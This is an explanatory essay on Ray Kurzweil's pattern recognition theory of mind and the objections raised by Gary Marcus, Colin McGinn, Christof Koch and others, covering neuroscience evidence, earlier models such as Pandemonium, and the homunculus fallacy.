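# Gary Marcus, Colin McGinn and other critics of Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind"

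## Kurzweil's theory that the mind is a hierarchy of pattern recognizers

*How to Create a Mind* is a 2012 book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argues that nearly all human thought comes from one kind of small pattern-recognizing circuit, repeated about 300 million times in the brain, and that engineers who copy the design can build a machine with a mind. The book's two best-known critics are the psychologist Gary Marcus and the philosopher Colin McGinn. Marcus argued that the theory was neither new nor properly tested, and that it was too general to explain human psychology. McGinn denied that most of mental life is recognition. He also denied that neurons recognize anything, because he thought only a conscious person can.

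Kurzweil's background is in engineering. He built machines that read printed text aloud for blind people, and in the 1980s and 1990s he led a team that developed speech recognition software. The public knows him better as a futurist. In *Brain Building?*, the historian McCray (2013) calls him the most visible advocate of the Singularity, the idea that exponential progress in technology will end in a rupture in human history. The 2012 book has a narrower subject, which Kurzweil calls the pattern recognition theory of mind (PRTM). The theory concerns the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain that scientists associate with perception, language and reasoning.

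### From strokes to words

The basic unit of the PRTM is the pattern recognizer, a group of roughly 100 neurons that becomes active when enough parts of one particular pattern are present or expected. Kurzweil usually explains it with the printed word "apple". Recognizers at the bottom of the hierarchy respond to simple strokes, and one of them responds only to the crossbar of a capital A. When it becomes active, it sends a signal to a recognizer for the whole letter at the level above, which also receives signals from the recognizers for the two slanting lines. If the combined input is strong enough, the letter recognizer becomes active and signals to recognizers for words that contain an A.

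Some parts count more than others, so the brain can still recognize a pattern when a stroke is missing or distorted. The brain also keeps many copies of common patterns. Kurzweil told NPR that a person may start with thousands of recognizers for that one crossbar and later give some of them up to make room for new material.

About ten levels above words, Kurzweil says, a recognizer takes input from several senses at once (a certain fabric, a voice, a perfume) and becomes active when his wife enters the room. Recognizers for humour, irony and beauty are near the top. He insists that these are built the same way as the one for the crossbar, and that all the extra sophistication is in the levels beneath them. In his theory, nobody is born with this hierarchy. The wiring inside each module stays fixed, but the connections between modules change with experience, and a child forms them about one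 level at a time.

Signals also travel down the hierarchy, making expected patterns easier to recognize. In Kurzweil's TED talk *Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, the "apple" recognizer receives A, P, P and L, then sends a signal down to the recognizers for E. This lowers their thresholds, the amount of evidence they need to become active, so they respond to a sloppy E that would not ordinarily activate them.

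Some arithmetic shows how much difference this can make. The numbers are an illustration and not Kurzweil's own. Suppose a reader sees APPL followed by a smudge that could be either E or F. The shape alone slightly favours F: give it a likelihood of 0.6 if the letter is F and 0.4 if it is E. The context strongly favours E, so before looking at the smudge the reader should give E a probability of 0.95 and F a probability of 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior expectation, multiplies the two numbers for each letter and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

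Probability of E = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.38 / 0.41 ≈ 0.93

Without the context, E would have had a probability of 0.4 and the reader would have settled on F. With it, the shape would have to favour F by more than 19 to 1 for the reader to choose F. Lowering a threshold has roughly this effect. But a reader who strongly expects an E will sometimes see one where the printer set an F, a mistake familiar to anyone who has proofread their own writing.

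Whether neurons carry out anything like this calculation is a separate question. Kurzweil says the recognizers communicate through networks of probabilities. A sympathetic review at Fourmilab more carefully uses the same smudged "apple" only to illustrate hierarchical recognition, without suggesting that the brain literally works this way.

### Four claims

The PRTM bundles together several claims, and it helps to separate them because the critics attack different ones.

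1. The neocortex is hierarchical. It represents complex things as arrangements of simpler things.
2. Its modules are uniform. There are about 300 million of them, with about 100 neurons each, and they all run the same algorithm.
3. The same mechanism produces memory, reasoning and creativity as well as perception.
4. A machine with this design would have a mind.

Hierarchy is the mildest of Kurzweil's claims. One can accept it and still think that different levels or regions work in quite different ways. Kurzweil knows that his claim of uniformity is more contentious. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that it runs counter to the spirit of much neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions.

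In the part of his review that appears in Berfrois' *Mind Out*, McGinn says that Kurzweil feels entitled to a general theory of mind because he takes the anatomy and function to be the same everywhere. But even if every module does the same thing, Kurzweil still has to show that this thing is recognition, and that recognition is enough for the rest of thought.

Kurzweil partly explains how his theory would extend to memory and creativity. He holds that remembering reactivates the patterns that were active in the original experience, and that the brain stores these patterns as ordered lists. Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013) says this would surprise many psychologists, who regard memory as a living network rather than a store of facts. For creativity, he relies on metaphor, the use of a pattern from one field to solve a problem in another. For example, he compares evolution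 to a gas in an open beaker. Each molecule moves at random, but virtually all of them eventually leave. The comparison helps him see how undirected evolutionary changes could still lead towards greater complexity. This is a reasonable example of analogical thinking, but it doesn't explain how a circuit that detects strokes and letters would find the analogy, or tell a good analogy from a bad one.

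The claim about machines can mean two things. One is that a computer could do whatever a brain does. Kurzweil argues that the brain processes information, and that a computer with the right software and enough speed and memory can do the same processing. He estimates that this would take about a hundred trillion calculations a second and 20 billion bytes of memory.

The other meaning is that the computer would be conscious, and Kurzweil is more tentative about this than the book's title suggests. He told NPR that no experiment could settle whether a machine is conscious. His own position, which he called a philosophical leap of faith, is that we will accept machines as conscious once their emotional subtlety convinces us. The Prospect reviewer objected that fooling people into thinking a machine is conscious does not make it conscious. That seems right, because Kurzweil's prediction is about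 what people will believe, and it could come true even if the machines have no experiences.

### Kurzweil's grounds

Kurzweil opens his case with thought experiments, one of which asks the reader to recite the alphabet and then recite it backwards. Most people find the second task very hard, although they know every letter. He concludes that the brain stores memories as sequences and retrieves them in their original order. Stolyarov, in *Review of Ray Kurzweil's “How to Create a Mind”*, reported that he recited the alphabet backwards without a mistake on his first attempt, only more slowly. His report shows that the task is possible without practice, but the slowness is what one would expect if the memory runs forwards. A bigger problem for Kurzweil is that any system that learns a list in one direction will tend to be worse at recalling it in the other, whether or not it has a hierarchy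 of 300 million uniform modules.

In the other thought experiment, Kurzweil asks the reader to picture someone they have met only once or twice. The image is usually poor, and he infers that the brain holds no pictures, videos or sound recordings, only sequences of patterns from which it has to reconstruct a face. This is somewhat plausible, but it relies on introspection, which reveals much more about what people can recall than about the form in which the brain stores it.

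Kurzweil argues more directly from anatomy. The neocortex looks much the same throughout, and one region can sometimes take over the work of another. In people born blind, for example, an area that normally processes the edges of visual objects helps process language. How far this evidence supports his theory is disputed, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, whose review McCray quotes, judged Kurzweil's knowledge of neuroscience inadequate to the task.

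Kurzweil cites a surgical case as evidence for the upper levels of the hierarchy. Surgeons were operating on the brain of a girl who was awake, and she laughed whenever they stimulated one spot. They first thought they had triggered a reflex, but then realized that she was finding everything funny, including the surgeons standing there. Kurzweil takes the spot to be one of her recognizers for humour. The case is decent evidence that activity in a small area can make things seem funny. But it doesn't reveal how that area works, so it can't show that the circuit for recognizing humour is the same as the one for recognizing the crossbar in a capital A.

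Kurzweil's last argument for the theory comes from his own career. His team developed speech recognition methods that worked, and he came to think that their mathematics was very similar to what goes on in the neocortex. McGinn and the Prospect reviewer both noted, with some amusement, that his account of human thought resembled his own inventions. Kurzweil argues that language is a product of the neocortex and that its hierarchical structure closely mirrors the structure of our thinking, so a method that handles language well may have captured something about the brain. But it may have captured only something about language. Engineers can often solve a problem differently from the way evolution did, so success at the task doesn't show that the method works as the brain does.

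### The recipe for a digital mind

Kurzweil's plan for building a mind starts from the same speech software. Its central technique is the hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a sequence of things one cannot observe from a sequence one can. In speech recognition, the computer receives sounds and must infer the words the speaker intended. The model contains a set of possible hidden states. For each state, it has the probability of moving to each other state next and the probability of producing each observable sound. The software uses these probabilities to calculate which sequence of states best accounts for the sounds, combining evidence with expectation as the reader of the smudged E does.

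In a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a state can contain a smaller model, as a phrase contains words and a word contains speech sounds. According to a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, *How to create a mind 7* (2012), each state corresponds to a pattern recognizer in the brain, and the transition probabilities correspond to the strengths of the connections between neurons.

Such a model can learn many of its probabilities from data, but somebody has to choose certain settings before the learning starts. Kurzweil calls these "God parameters", and he chose them with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modeled on natural selection. The programmer creates many versions of the system with different settings and tests them all. The program then combines and randomly alters the settings of the best performers to produce a new generation, and the cycle repeats.

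The chapter notes single out one experiment with this method as impressive. Kurzweil's team altered the speech model so that some activity leaked from one state to another, an apparent defect, and ran the genetic algorithm again. The new version predicted about as well as the old one, but with totally different settings. The leaky model did worse with the original settings. The notes suggest that if real neurons leak or misfire, evolution could have tuned the rest of the brain to compensate, and the resulting settings might look very odd to anyone who didn't know about the leak.

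In *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine extract from the book, Kurzweil (2013) says that a hierarchical system can learn only one or two levels at a time, and preferably one. He would therefore start with networks that can already recognize speech, printed characters and the structures of ordinary language, and have them read the same documents repeatedly. The system would learn another conceptual level on each pass, as a person does when rereading a difficult book. It would store several copies of common patterns, but limit the number to save memory.

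Kurzweil then adds parts that are not pattern recognizers in the ordinary sense. A "critical thinking module" would run constantly in the background and check the system's ideas against one another. When two ideas conflicted, it would try to reject one or find a more general idea that explains both. Another module would look for open questions in every discipline and search unrelated fields for solutions. The machine would also follow many lists at once, while a person can apparently manage about four.

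Finally, Kurzweil wants a store of codified knowledge, meaning facts and methods that people have checked and written into a program by hand. His model is Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering system that computes answers from curated data. When asked how many prime numbers are below a million, it calculates the answer, 78,498, instead of looking for a web page that mentions it. Its creator, Stephen Wolfram, estimated that it was right about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for good systems that learn from data. Kurzweil pointed out that users had learned which questions to ask each kind of system, so the figures are hard to compare. He wants to combine both kinds in one machine, and remarked that the combination essentially describes a human with a computer.

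Kurzweil told O'Keefe that he had consistently given 2029 as the date for a functioning artificial brain. He kept that date when he republished an account of the theory in 2022 as *A conversation on creating a mind*.

The extra parts fit poorly with the idea that one mechanism does everything. Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, accepted Kurzweil's aim of a unified theory but complained that the book falls short of it. The two background modules need their own machinery, and so does the recognizers' self-organization, for which Kurzweil uses linear programming, a technique for finding the best solution within fixed limits. Du Castel thought a properly unified theory would treat consistency checking, metaphor and self-organization as further patterns, and he proposed a model that both recognizes inputs and produces actions.

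Kurzweil's partial answer is that human brains have no critical thinking module, which is why people can comfortably hold inconsistent beliefs, so the module is meant to improve on the brain rather than describe it. But people do sometimes notice their own contradictions, and they do find analogies between distant fields. If recognizers alone are enough for humans to do this, it isn't obvious why the machine should need separate modules for it.

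## Marcus's charge that the theory is old, untested and too general

Gary Marcus, then a research psychologist at New York University, reviewed *How to Create a Mind* for The New Yorker on 15 November 2012, two days after the book came out, under the title *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*. He praised Kurzweil's explanations of computer algorithms and the passages on Alan Turing and John von Neumann, but found little to praise in the theory itself. Marcus was unlikely to favor a theory with one mechanism, since he had argued in an earlier book, *Kluge*, that evolution put the human mind together haphazardly. A month after the review, he discussed both that idea and the PRTM with Danaylov (2012), in *Gary Marcus on AI*.

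### Older models

Marcus wrote that the only new thing about the PRTM was its name. The basic idea goes back at least to Pandemonium, a design for pattern recognition that the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge published in 1959. Selfridge divided the work among simple processes that he called demons. The lowest demons hold the input, and those above them compute its features. Each demon at the next level stands for one pattern and adds up the features, weighting some more than others. A final demon picks the pattern with the most support. The program learns by adjusting the weights, and it can also drop useless features and make new ones from those that work. Pandemonium already has much of Kurzweil's design, including something like his genetic algorithm. But it has only a few levels, and no signals travel down to make an expected pattern easier to recognize.

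Marcus pointed to the neocognitron, a neural network for recognizing handwritten characters that the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1980. It alternates two kinds of layer. In the first, each cell detects a feature at a particular place in the image. In the second, a cell becomes active if any of several neighbouring detectors for the same feature is active, so the network still recognizes a character that has shifted a little. Stacking these layers lets the network combine strokes into whole characters. Like the PRTM, it repeats the same small circuit many times and learns the features from examples. In the 1980 version, however, signals travel only from lower layers to higher ones.

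The theory closest to Kurzweil's is Jeff Hawkins's hierarchical temporal memory. Hawkins argued in 2004 that every region of the neocortex runs the same algorithm, which learns sequences and predicts what comes next. Both theories include hierarchy, uniformity and top-down expectation. Kurzweil acknowledges the resemblance in his book, but says his recognizers also store the expected size of each part of a pattern and how much that size varies.

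In speech, size means duration, and a plain hidden Markov model handles duration badly. At each time step it stays in its current state with a fixed probability *a*, so the probability that a sound lasts exactly *d* steps is

P(d) = a^(d − 1) × (1 − a)

The average duration is 1/(1 − *a*) steps, but the most likely duration is a single step, whatever the value of *a*. If a vowel lasts 12 steps on average, *a* is 11/12, and under the model a one-step vowel is about 2.6 times as likely as a 12-step one, which is absurd. If the recognizer instead stores an expected size of 12 steps with a standard deviation of 3, and durations follow a bell curve, a one-step vowel is roughly 800 times less likely than a 12-step one.

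This helps a program that has to tell long vowels from short ones. But speech engineers had been adding explicit durations to hidden Markov models since the 1980s, and the change affects only what each module stores. Kurzweil and Hawkins still agree that the modules are all alike and that they do nearly all of our thinking. So Marcus seems to be right that the theory isn't new, although an old theory can be true. Its age matters mostly because people had already built many machines along these lines, and Marcus thought they had often worked badly.

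### What would count as a test

Marcus argued that a theory like this has to be proven in a working computer model, and that Kurzweil had built none whose behaviour one could compare with people's. Kurzweil's speech software isn't such a model, because his team tuned it to transcribe accurately rather than to reproduce human listeners' mistakes.

The comparison Marcus wanted was feasible. In 1981 the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of reading in which units for strokes activate units for letters, letters activate words, and words send signals back down to their letters. This is nearly the same as Kurzweil's "apple" example. They built the model to explain why people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately inside a word than on its own, and they checked its output against reading experiments. Kurzweil could have done something similar, for example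 by predicting how often readers will mistake a smudged F for an E after APPL and after a random string of letters.

Simson Garfinkel (2013), reviewing *How to Create a Mind* for The Washington Post, went further and wrote that the PRTM is not a theory because nobody can test it. He reported that many critics thought Kurzweil went too far in inferring from the brain's adaptability that identical modules all run a single algorithm. Yet Garfinkel also wrote that the next three decades would show who was right, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the theory is untestable. It would be fairer to say that parts of the PRTM are testable, but Kurzweil didn't specify which results would count against it.

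Kurzweil's estimate of the number of cortical modules shows the problem. *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) quotes an August 2010 reply in which Kurzweil wrote that the basic module is repeated about a billion times. By 2012 his figure was 300 million. At 100 neurons each, those modules would need 30 billion neurons, but Frederico Azevedo and colleagues had estimated in 2009 that the human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion. Kurzweil could cut his figure by two thirds, or halve it again, without changing anything else in the theory, so it isn't really a prediction.

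Christof Koch criticized Kurzweil's evidence in a review that Science published in February 2013 and that Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* quotes at length. Koch wrote that Kurzweil had mistaken the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, for cortex. He wrote that Kurzweil had also mistaken apical dendrites, the long branches on which some neurons receive signals, for axons, which carry signals away. The second mistake matters because Kurzweil's theory depends on which signals go up the hierarchy and which come down. Koch also objected to the picture of identical building blocks, saying that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, each with its own shape, signaling and active genes.

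Vice quotes more of the review, in which Koch complained that Kurzweil had picked a handful of supportive papers from the tens of thousands that neuroscientists publish each year. Koch added that neuroscientists could not yet make sense even of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells. This is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's timetable, but it is weaker evidence against his theory, because one can sometimes discover the principle of a system without understanding every part.

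Koch also objected to Kurzweil's claim that only mammals think hierarchically, because only mammals have a neocortex. He said this denies higher mental abilities to birds, insects and octopuses. Some crows make tools, and if they can do that with a differently built brain, sophisticated thought doesn't require the layout of the neocortex. That makes it harder to infer how people think from that layout.

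### Grids and columns

Some of Kurzweil's anatomical evidence was only months old. In March 2012 Van Wedeen and colleagues reported in Science that the long fibres connecting different parts of the brain form a grid. They had scanned people and several other primates with diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water. Water moves more easily along a nerve fibre than across it, so the scan estimates which way the fibres run in each small block of tissue. The fibres appeared to lie in curved sheets and cross at right angles, like threads in cloth. Kurzweil took this regularity as a sign that the whole neocortex runs a common algorithm.

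Marco Catani and colleagues challenged Wedeen's grid in Science later that year. They measured fibre crossings across the whole brain and concluded that the grid was most likely an artefact of his method. Resolution is a serious problem for any such scan. *Bridging the 3D geometrical organisation of white matter pathways* (Kjer, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even a block of tissue 32 thousandths of a millimetre wide contains many crossing fibres, and an MRI block is far larger. The paper's own x-ray images of monkey and mouse brains did show bundles of fibres arranged in thin layers, but the angles between the layers varied from one pathway to another.

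The best evidence from human tissue so far suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Heterogeneity of white-matter organization in the human brain*, Turschak, Yu and colleagues (2026) stained and imaged individual fibres in samples from one adult brain. Near the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, they found woven-looking layers that cross almost at right angles. In the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres, the fibres ran in tight parallel bundles. Just beneath the cortex, they formed a loose, seemingly random mesh. So a lattice exists in places, but it isn't the general plan, and it was missing from the tissue closest to the neocortex.

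Even a perfect grid would have given Kurzweil little evidence for his theory. The fibres run long distances beneath the cortex, while most of his theory is about what groups of 100 neurons do inside it. It is also hard to infer what a system computes from a regular layout. Manufacturers sell chips made of identical logic blocks on a regular grid of wires, and a customer can configure the same chip to decode video or to control a lift. An engineer could map every block and wire without learning which job the chip does. Kurzweil might welcome the comparison, because he thinks uniform circuits acquire their content through learning. But then he needs evidence about how they learn, and the same wiring is compatible with many learning rules.

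An older and better anatomical argument for uniformity comes from the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he found that neurons stacked vertically in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus, and he called such a stack a column. In 1978, according to *The life of the cortical column*, he extended the idea to the entire cortex, proposing that every column processes its input in the same way. Part of his evidence was a finding that a narrow cylinder of cortex contains about 110 neurons wherever it is sampled. Kurzweil's pattern recognizer, with its 100 or so neurons, is about the same size.

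Biologists have found modules of some kind in many mammals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* lists examples from the cat, the echidna and the platypus, and notes that columns occur in motor and association areas as well as sensory ones. Researchers dispute whether these modules are all the same kind of structure. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, argue that seven decades of research have failed to establish the column as a universal building block.

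They give several reasons. Under the microscope, columns have no clear edges, and in one set of measurements 90% of synapses connected with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the narrow column being studied. Many areas don't respond in columns at all. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of different features of sound are often confined to particular layers. The presence of columns also varies between species, and even within one. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond to lines at particular angles, but these cells aren't arranged in columns as they are in cats. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys researchers examined had no ocular dominance columns, which are groups of cells that favour one eye. Others had them in only part of the visual cortex, and their vision was intact. If monkeys can see normally with or without these columns, finding the columns doesn't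 show what, if anything, they contribute to sight.

Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists who still want a universal building block should replace the column with the "canonical microcircuit", a recurring pattern of connections between types of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. This circuit has no sharp boundaries, and it is not yet known whether it is the same in all mammals. A defender of Kurzweil could restate the PRTM in these terms and keep the idea of a common circuit. It would be much harder to keep 300 million separate units with fixed internal wiring and changeable external connections, because a circuit without sharp boundaries has no clear inside and outside.

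### How simple the brain's design could be

Kurzweil defended the simplicity of the brain's design against the biologist PZ Myers in August 2010 and against Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in October 2011. Both exchanges took place before the book was published, so neither was a reply to Marcus. If Kurzweil ever replied to Marcus directly, that reply is much less well known.

Kurzweil's main argument starts from the genome. Human DNA has about 3.2 billion letters, and each of the four possible letters takes two bits to write down, so the whole sequence fits in 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimates in his book that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes. He concludes that the brain's design must be fairly compact, and that critics who expect an artificial brain to need trillions of lines of code are wrong.

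Myers replied that one cannot measure the information in a seed and treat it as a limit on the complexity of everything that grows from it, because later interactions add information. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor, he wrote, doesn't tell anyone how much work it takes to write an operating system or a computer game. He granted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but said that each pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell there, is as unique as a snowflake and that the differences matter. Kurzweil has an answer to the snowflakes, since cells can differ because one shared process has given them different connections. The rest of the dispute is easier to judge with a definition from information theory. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. Then, roughly,

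K(adult brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(everything else that shapes the brain)

Kurzweil's figure limits the first term on the right-hand side. As Myers points out, it leaves out the second, which includes the chemistry of the fertilized egg and a lifetime of experience. Kurzweil could reply that he means only the initial design, and that his machine would get the rest by learning, as a child does.

However, a short program can be extremely hard to find. A few lines of code can draw the endlessly intricate Mandelbrot set, but someone with only the picture might never work out the formula. This was closer to Allen's worry. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes it, he thought that human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. He doubted that science would reach such an understanding by 2045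 without a massive acceleration. Kurzweil again cited the genome and the brain's repetitive structure, which support his view of how much there is to discover but don't show how long it will take. Vice's quotations from Koch support Allen's doubt, as does Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), which took a position between Kurzweil and Myers but noted that neuroscientists keep finding new levels of complexity as they learn more.

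The genome argument also supports the PRTM less than it may seem to. Although fifty million bytes is small for the design of a brain, it leaves room for hundreds of specialized algorithms, so the brain could still be the patchwork that Marcus expects.

### Rodents, language and tipping

Marcus's last argument was that the PRTM is too general to explain human psychology. Rats have a neocortex too, so a theory of what the neocortex does should fit them about as well as it fits us, yet rats don't talk. Marcus also asked how the theory could help explain why people lose their self-control, or why they leave a tip in a town they will never visit again.

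Kurzweil explains human language mostly by the quantity of neocortex. He writes that all mammals can think in hierarchies, but that the human neocortex passed a threshold at which its patterns became complex enough to count as ideas. More cortex probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice the human number. Whales may communicate in richer ways than people realize, but nobody has found anything like human grammar in their communication. Kurzweil would have to say what else is different about the human brain, and he has few options because his theory holds that the modules of the neocortex are identical.

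Kurzweil says more about self-control. He argues that our goals come from pleasure and fear centres in the older parts of the brain, and that the neocortex can redirect these drives into other pursuits. His account easily extends to a dieter who eats the cake because the old drive prevailed. But this explanation depends on a conflict between two systems, only one of which is the hierarchy of pattern recognizers, and it doesn't predict when either will prevail.

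Of the three cases, tipping shows the problem most clearly. Kurzweil could say that a diner has learned a pattern in which a meal ends with a tip, and that the pattern becomes active even far from home. If the diner left nothing, he could say that a different pattern had become active, one for strangers or for saving money. Because the theory fits both outcomes equally well, it explains neither. Psychologists and economists who study tipping have more specific explanations, such as a wish for approval or a habit of following social norms, which lead to different predictions about what people do when nobody is watching.

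It was reasonable for Marcus to ask Kurzweil about some typical human thoughts, such as those involved in restaurant etiquette, because Kurzweil subtitled his book *The Secret of Human Thought Revealed* and claims that one mechanism is behind nearly all of our thinking. Marcus was still asking a lot, since a theory of how cortical circuits work could be true and important without explaining such thoughts.

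Kurzweil's plan for a digital mind is less vulnerable to the charge that he offers one solution for everything, because it adds codified knowledge to the PRTM. But he makes this concession only for machines. When he proposes the combination, he repeats that the PRTM is how the human brain works, the claim Marcus disputed.

One of Kurzweil's favourite examples, the IBM computer Watson, also fits Marcus's view rather well. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Kurzweil describes it as hundreds of interacting subsystems, each considering millions of competing hypotheses. IBM's engineers got their results by combining many different methods, much as Marcus thinks evolution did.

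## McGinn's charge that Kurzweil misuses the word "recognition"

Colin McGinn, a British philosopher then at the University of Miami, reviewed *How to Create a Mind* in The New York Review of Books of 21 March 2013. While Marcus had mostly complained about missing evidence, McGinn objected to Kurzweil's use of "recognition", the theory's central word. He titled the review *Homunculism*, after the mistake he thought Kurzweil had made. He made two arguments, one about how much of thought is recognition and one about neurons.

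McGinn is best known for the view that human brains cannot understand consciousness. Campbell (2014) points out that Kurzweil's book mentions McGinn in passing but leaves this view out. Neither of McGinn's arguments against the PRTM depends on this view, so a reader can accept both arguments and still hope for a science of consciousness.

### Whether all thought is recognition

McGinn's argument about the scope of the theory runs roughly as follows.

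1. Pattern recognition belongs to perception.
2. Emotion, imagination, reasoning, willing and feeling pain are not perception.
3. So a theory of pattern recognition is not a theory of the mind as a whole.

His list of what the PRTM omits also includes moods, itches and silently talking to oneself.

The first premise is too narrow. A mathematician lying in the dark can recognize that a new problem is a version of an old one. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, classes recognition, identification and classification as cognitive activities. So recognition plays a part in reasoning, but only a part, because someone who can recognize a valid step in a proof may still be unable to come up with one.

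Pain is a harder case for Kurzweil. A patient under local anaesthetic can watch the surgeon cut and recognize the damage without feeling pain. An amputee can feel pain in a missing foot, where there is no injury to recognize. Recognizing damage seems to be different from being in pain, even if the two usually occur together.

Kurzweil does consider emotion. He told O'Keefe that it is not a sideshow to intelligence, and that being funny or expressing love convincingly is at intelligence's cutting edge. He also uses "pattern" more broadly than McGinn's argument allows. On his theory, remembering reactivates the patterns of the original experience, and much of our thinking consists of one pattern triggering another without anything in view, so pattern recognizers do more than recognize.

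This answers McGinn, but only by weakening Kurzweil's claim. If "recognition" means that a module becomes active because its pattern is present, the PRTM makes a definite claim, and McGinn's examples count against it. If it means only that a module becomes active, for whatever reason, the examples don't count against the theory, but "all thought is pattern recognition" then means little more than that groups of cortical neurons are active whenever somebody thinks, which McGinn also believes.

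A more interesting claim between these extremes is that memory and imagination use the same circuits as perception. This could turn out to be false, but there is some evidence for it. In 2000 Kathleen O'Craven and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people who were imagining faces or places. They found activity, though weaker, in the regions that respond when people see faces or places. Kurzweil's wider use of the word therefore has some support in the case of imagination.

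Even so, reuse leaves a lot unexplained. A person can see an apple, remember one, want one, or doubt that there are any left. If the "apple" recognizer is active in all four cases, it can't be what makes them different. Kurzweil could explain wanting by the pleasure centres in the older parts of the brain, but doubting isn't obviously a pleasure or a fear. He could add patterns for doubting and intending, but he would have to say what those patterns are and how they act on the "apple" recognizer. Otherwise he has only named doubting and intending without explaining them, and the theory is again too general in the way Marcus complained of.

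Kurzweil's treatment of emotion fits poorly with the idea of one uniform circuit. Raymond Tallis, a British physician and philosopher who reviewed the book for Prospect, noticed that it describes individual spindle cells, a rare type of large neuron, as "involved" in moral judgements. If every module works the same way, it is odd that moral judgement would need a special kind of cell.

### Whether neurons can recognize anything

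McGinn's other argument would apply even if all thought were recognition.

1. Only a conscious subject can recognize things or process information.
2. Neurons are not conscious subjects, either singly or in groups of 100.
3. So neurons neither recognize things nor process information.

McGinn argues that saying otherwise commits the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining what a person does by crediting a part of the person with the same ability. "Homunculus" is Latin for "little man". If a little man in the head recognizes the letter A for us, we still have to explain how he does it, and adding a second little man inside the first would not help.

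Kurzweil invites this criticism by writing that a neuron "shouts" when it "sees" its pattern, where McGinn would say that it fires when it receives certain stimuli. But McGinn was also attacking ordinary neuroscience. Piippo (2013), in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy*, quotes his objection to textbooks in which bits of the brain "send signals" and "receive messages". McGinn wrote that scientists have observed chemicals in the brain but can hardly claim to have observed information there. People have information because of what their brains do, but it doesn't follow that their brains have it.

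Tallis made a similar point more rudely, calling Kurzweil "a professor of transferred epithets". Kurzweil writes that small groups of neurons consider their inputs and form expectations, and that even carbon atoms create "rich information structures". Tallis thought that using the same words so freely for people, brains and computers created an illusion that the barrier between brain and mind had been broken down.

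The neuroscientist Joe Herbert, an emeritus professor at Cambridge, responded to McGinn's review in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed on 23 May 2013. He called the review "devastating" and agreed that computers and brains recognize patterns in different ways. But he insisted that assemblies of neurons do recognize, read and understand, and that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". He also denied that information needs someone to understand it. When he overhears people speaking Polish, he argued, what they say is information even though he understands none of it. Likewise, neurons can exchange signals that neuroscientists have not yet decoded.

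McGinn argued that both examples supported his own view. He replied that Polish carries information because somebody can understand it, even if Herbert can't. He also said that wings enable a bird to fly but do not themselves fly.

On information, Herbert has the better case. Information theory has a measure that requires nobody to understand anything. Suppose the letters E and F are equally common, and a group of neurons fires for E and stays silent for F, but gets one letter in ten wrong. The information its activity carries about the letter is

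1 + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

where 1 bit would be a perfect match. This is a fact about how often two events go together, and it would hold if nobody ever measured it. McGinn could reply that such information has no meaning, and that it is far too common to amount to thought. That is fair. Liver cells respond to insulin, so by this measure they carry information about blood sugar. McGinn compared the brain to the liver to show that neither processes information, but the comparison fits at least as well with the view that both do.

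The wing example is less decisive than it looks. Although we say that birds fly, not wings, we also say that hearts pump blood and stomachs digest food. Some verbs apply to a part, some to the whole animal, and some to either. McGinn needs a reason to group "recognize" with "fly" rather than with "digest", and the example doesn't give one.

McGinn's reply to Herbert contains a useful distinction. He accepts that when neural activity corresponds to a particular thought, people may loosely say the activity has the thought, as shorthand for a truth about the person. When there is no corresponding mental act, he says, the shorthand stands for nothing. By this rule, Kurzweil may say that a recognizer near the top of the hierarchy recognizes his wife, because he recognizes her too. But fluent readers don't notice the crossbar of each A, so there is no mental act for the crossbar recognizer's "recognition"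 to be shorthand for. The same must be true of a great many of the 300 million recognizers.

### Parts and wholes

McGinn bases his argument on consciousness, but the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker had already given a version that doesn't depend on it. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they described a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes), the mistake of applying to a part of an animal a description that makes sense only for the whole animal. Their argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that we learn words like "see" and "believe" from what living creatures do. A woman who recognizes a friend in the street may wave and call out her name, but nothing a neuron does could count as recognizing the friend or as failing to. Bennett and Hacker therefore call the claim that a neuron recognizes an E senseless,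 rather than false as McGinn does.

They allow scientists to give an old word a new technical meaning, as long as the scientists don't draw conclusions that only the old meaning supports. This seems a better way to judge Kurzweil's use of "recognition" than banning the word.

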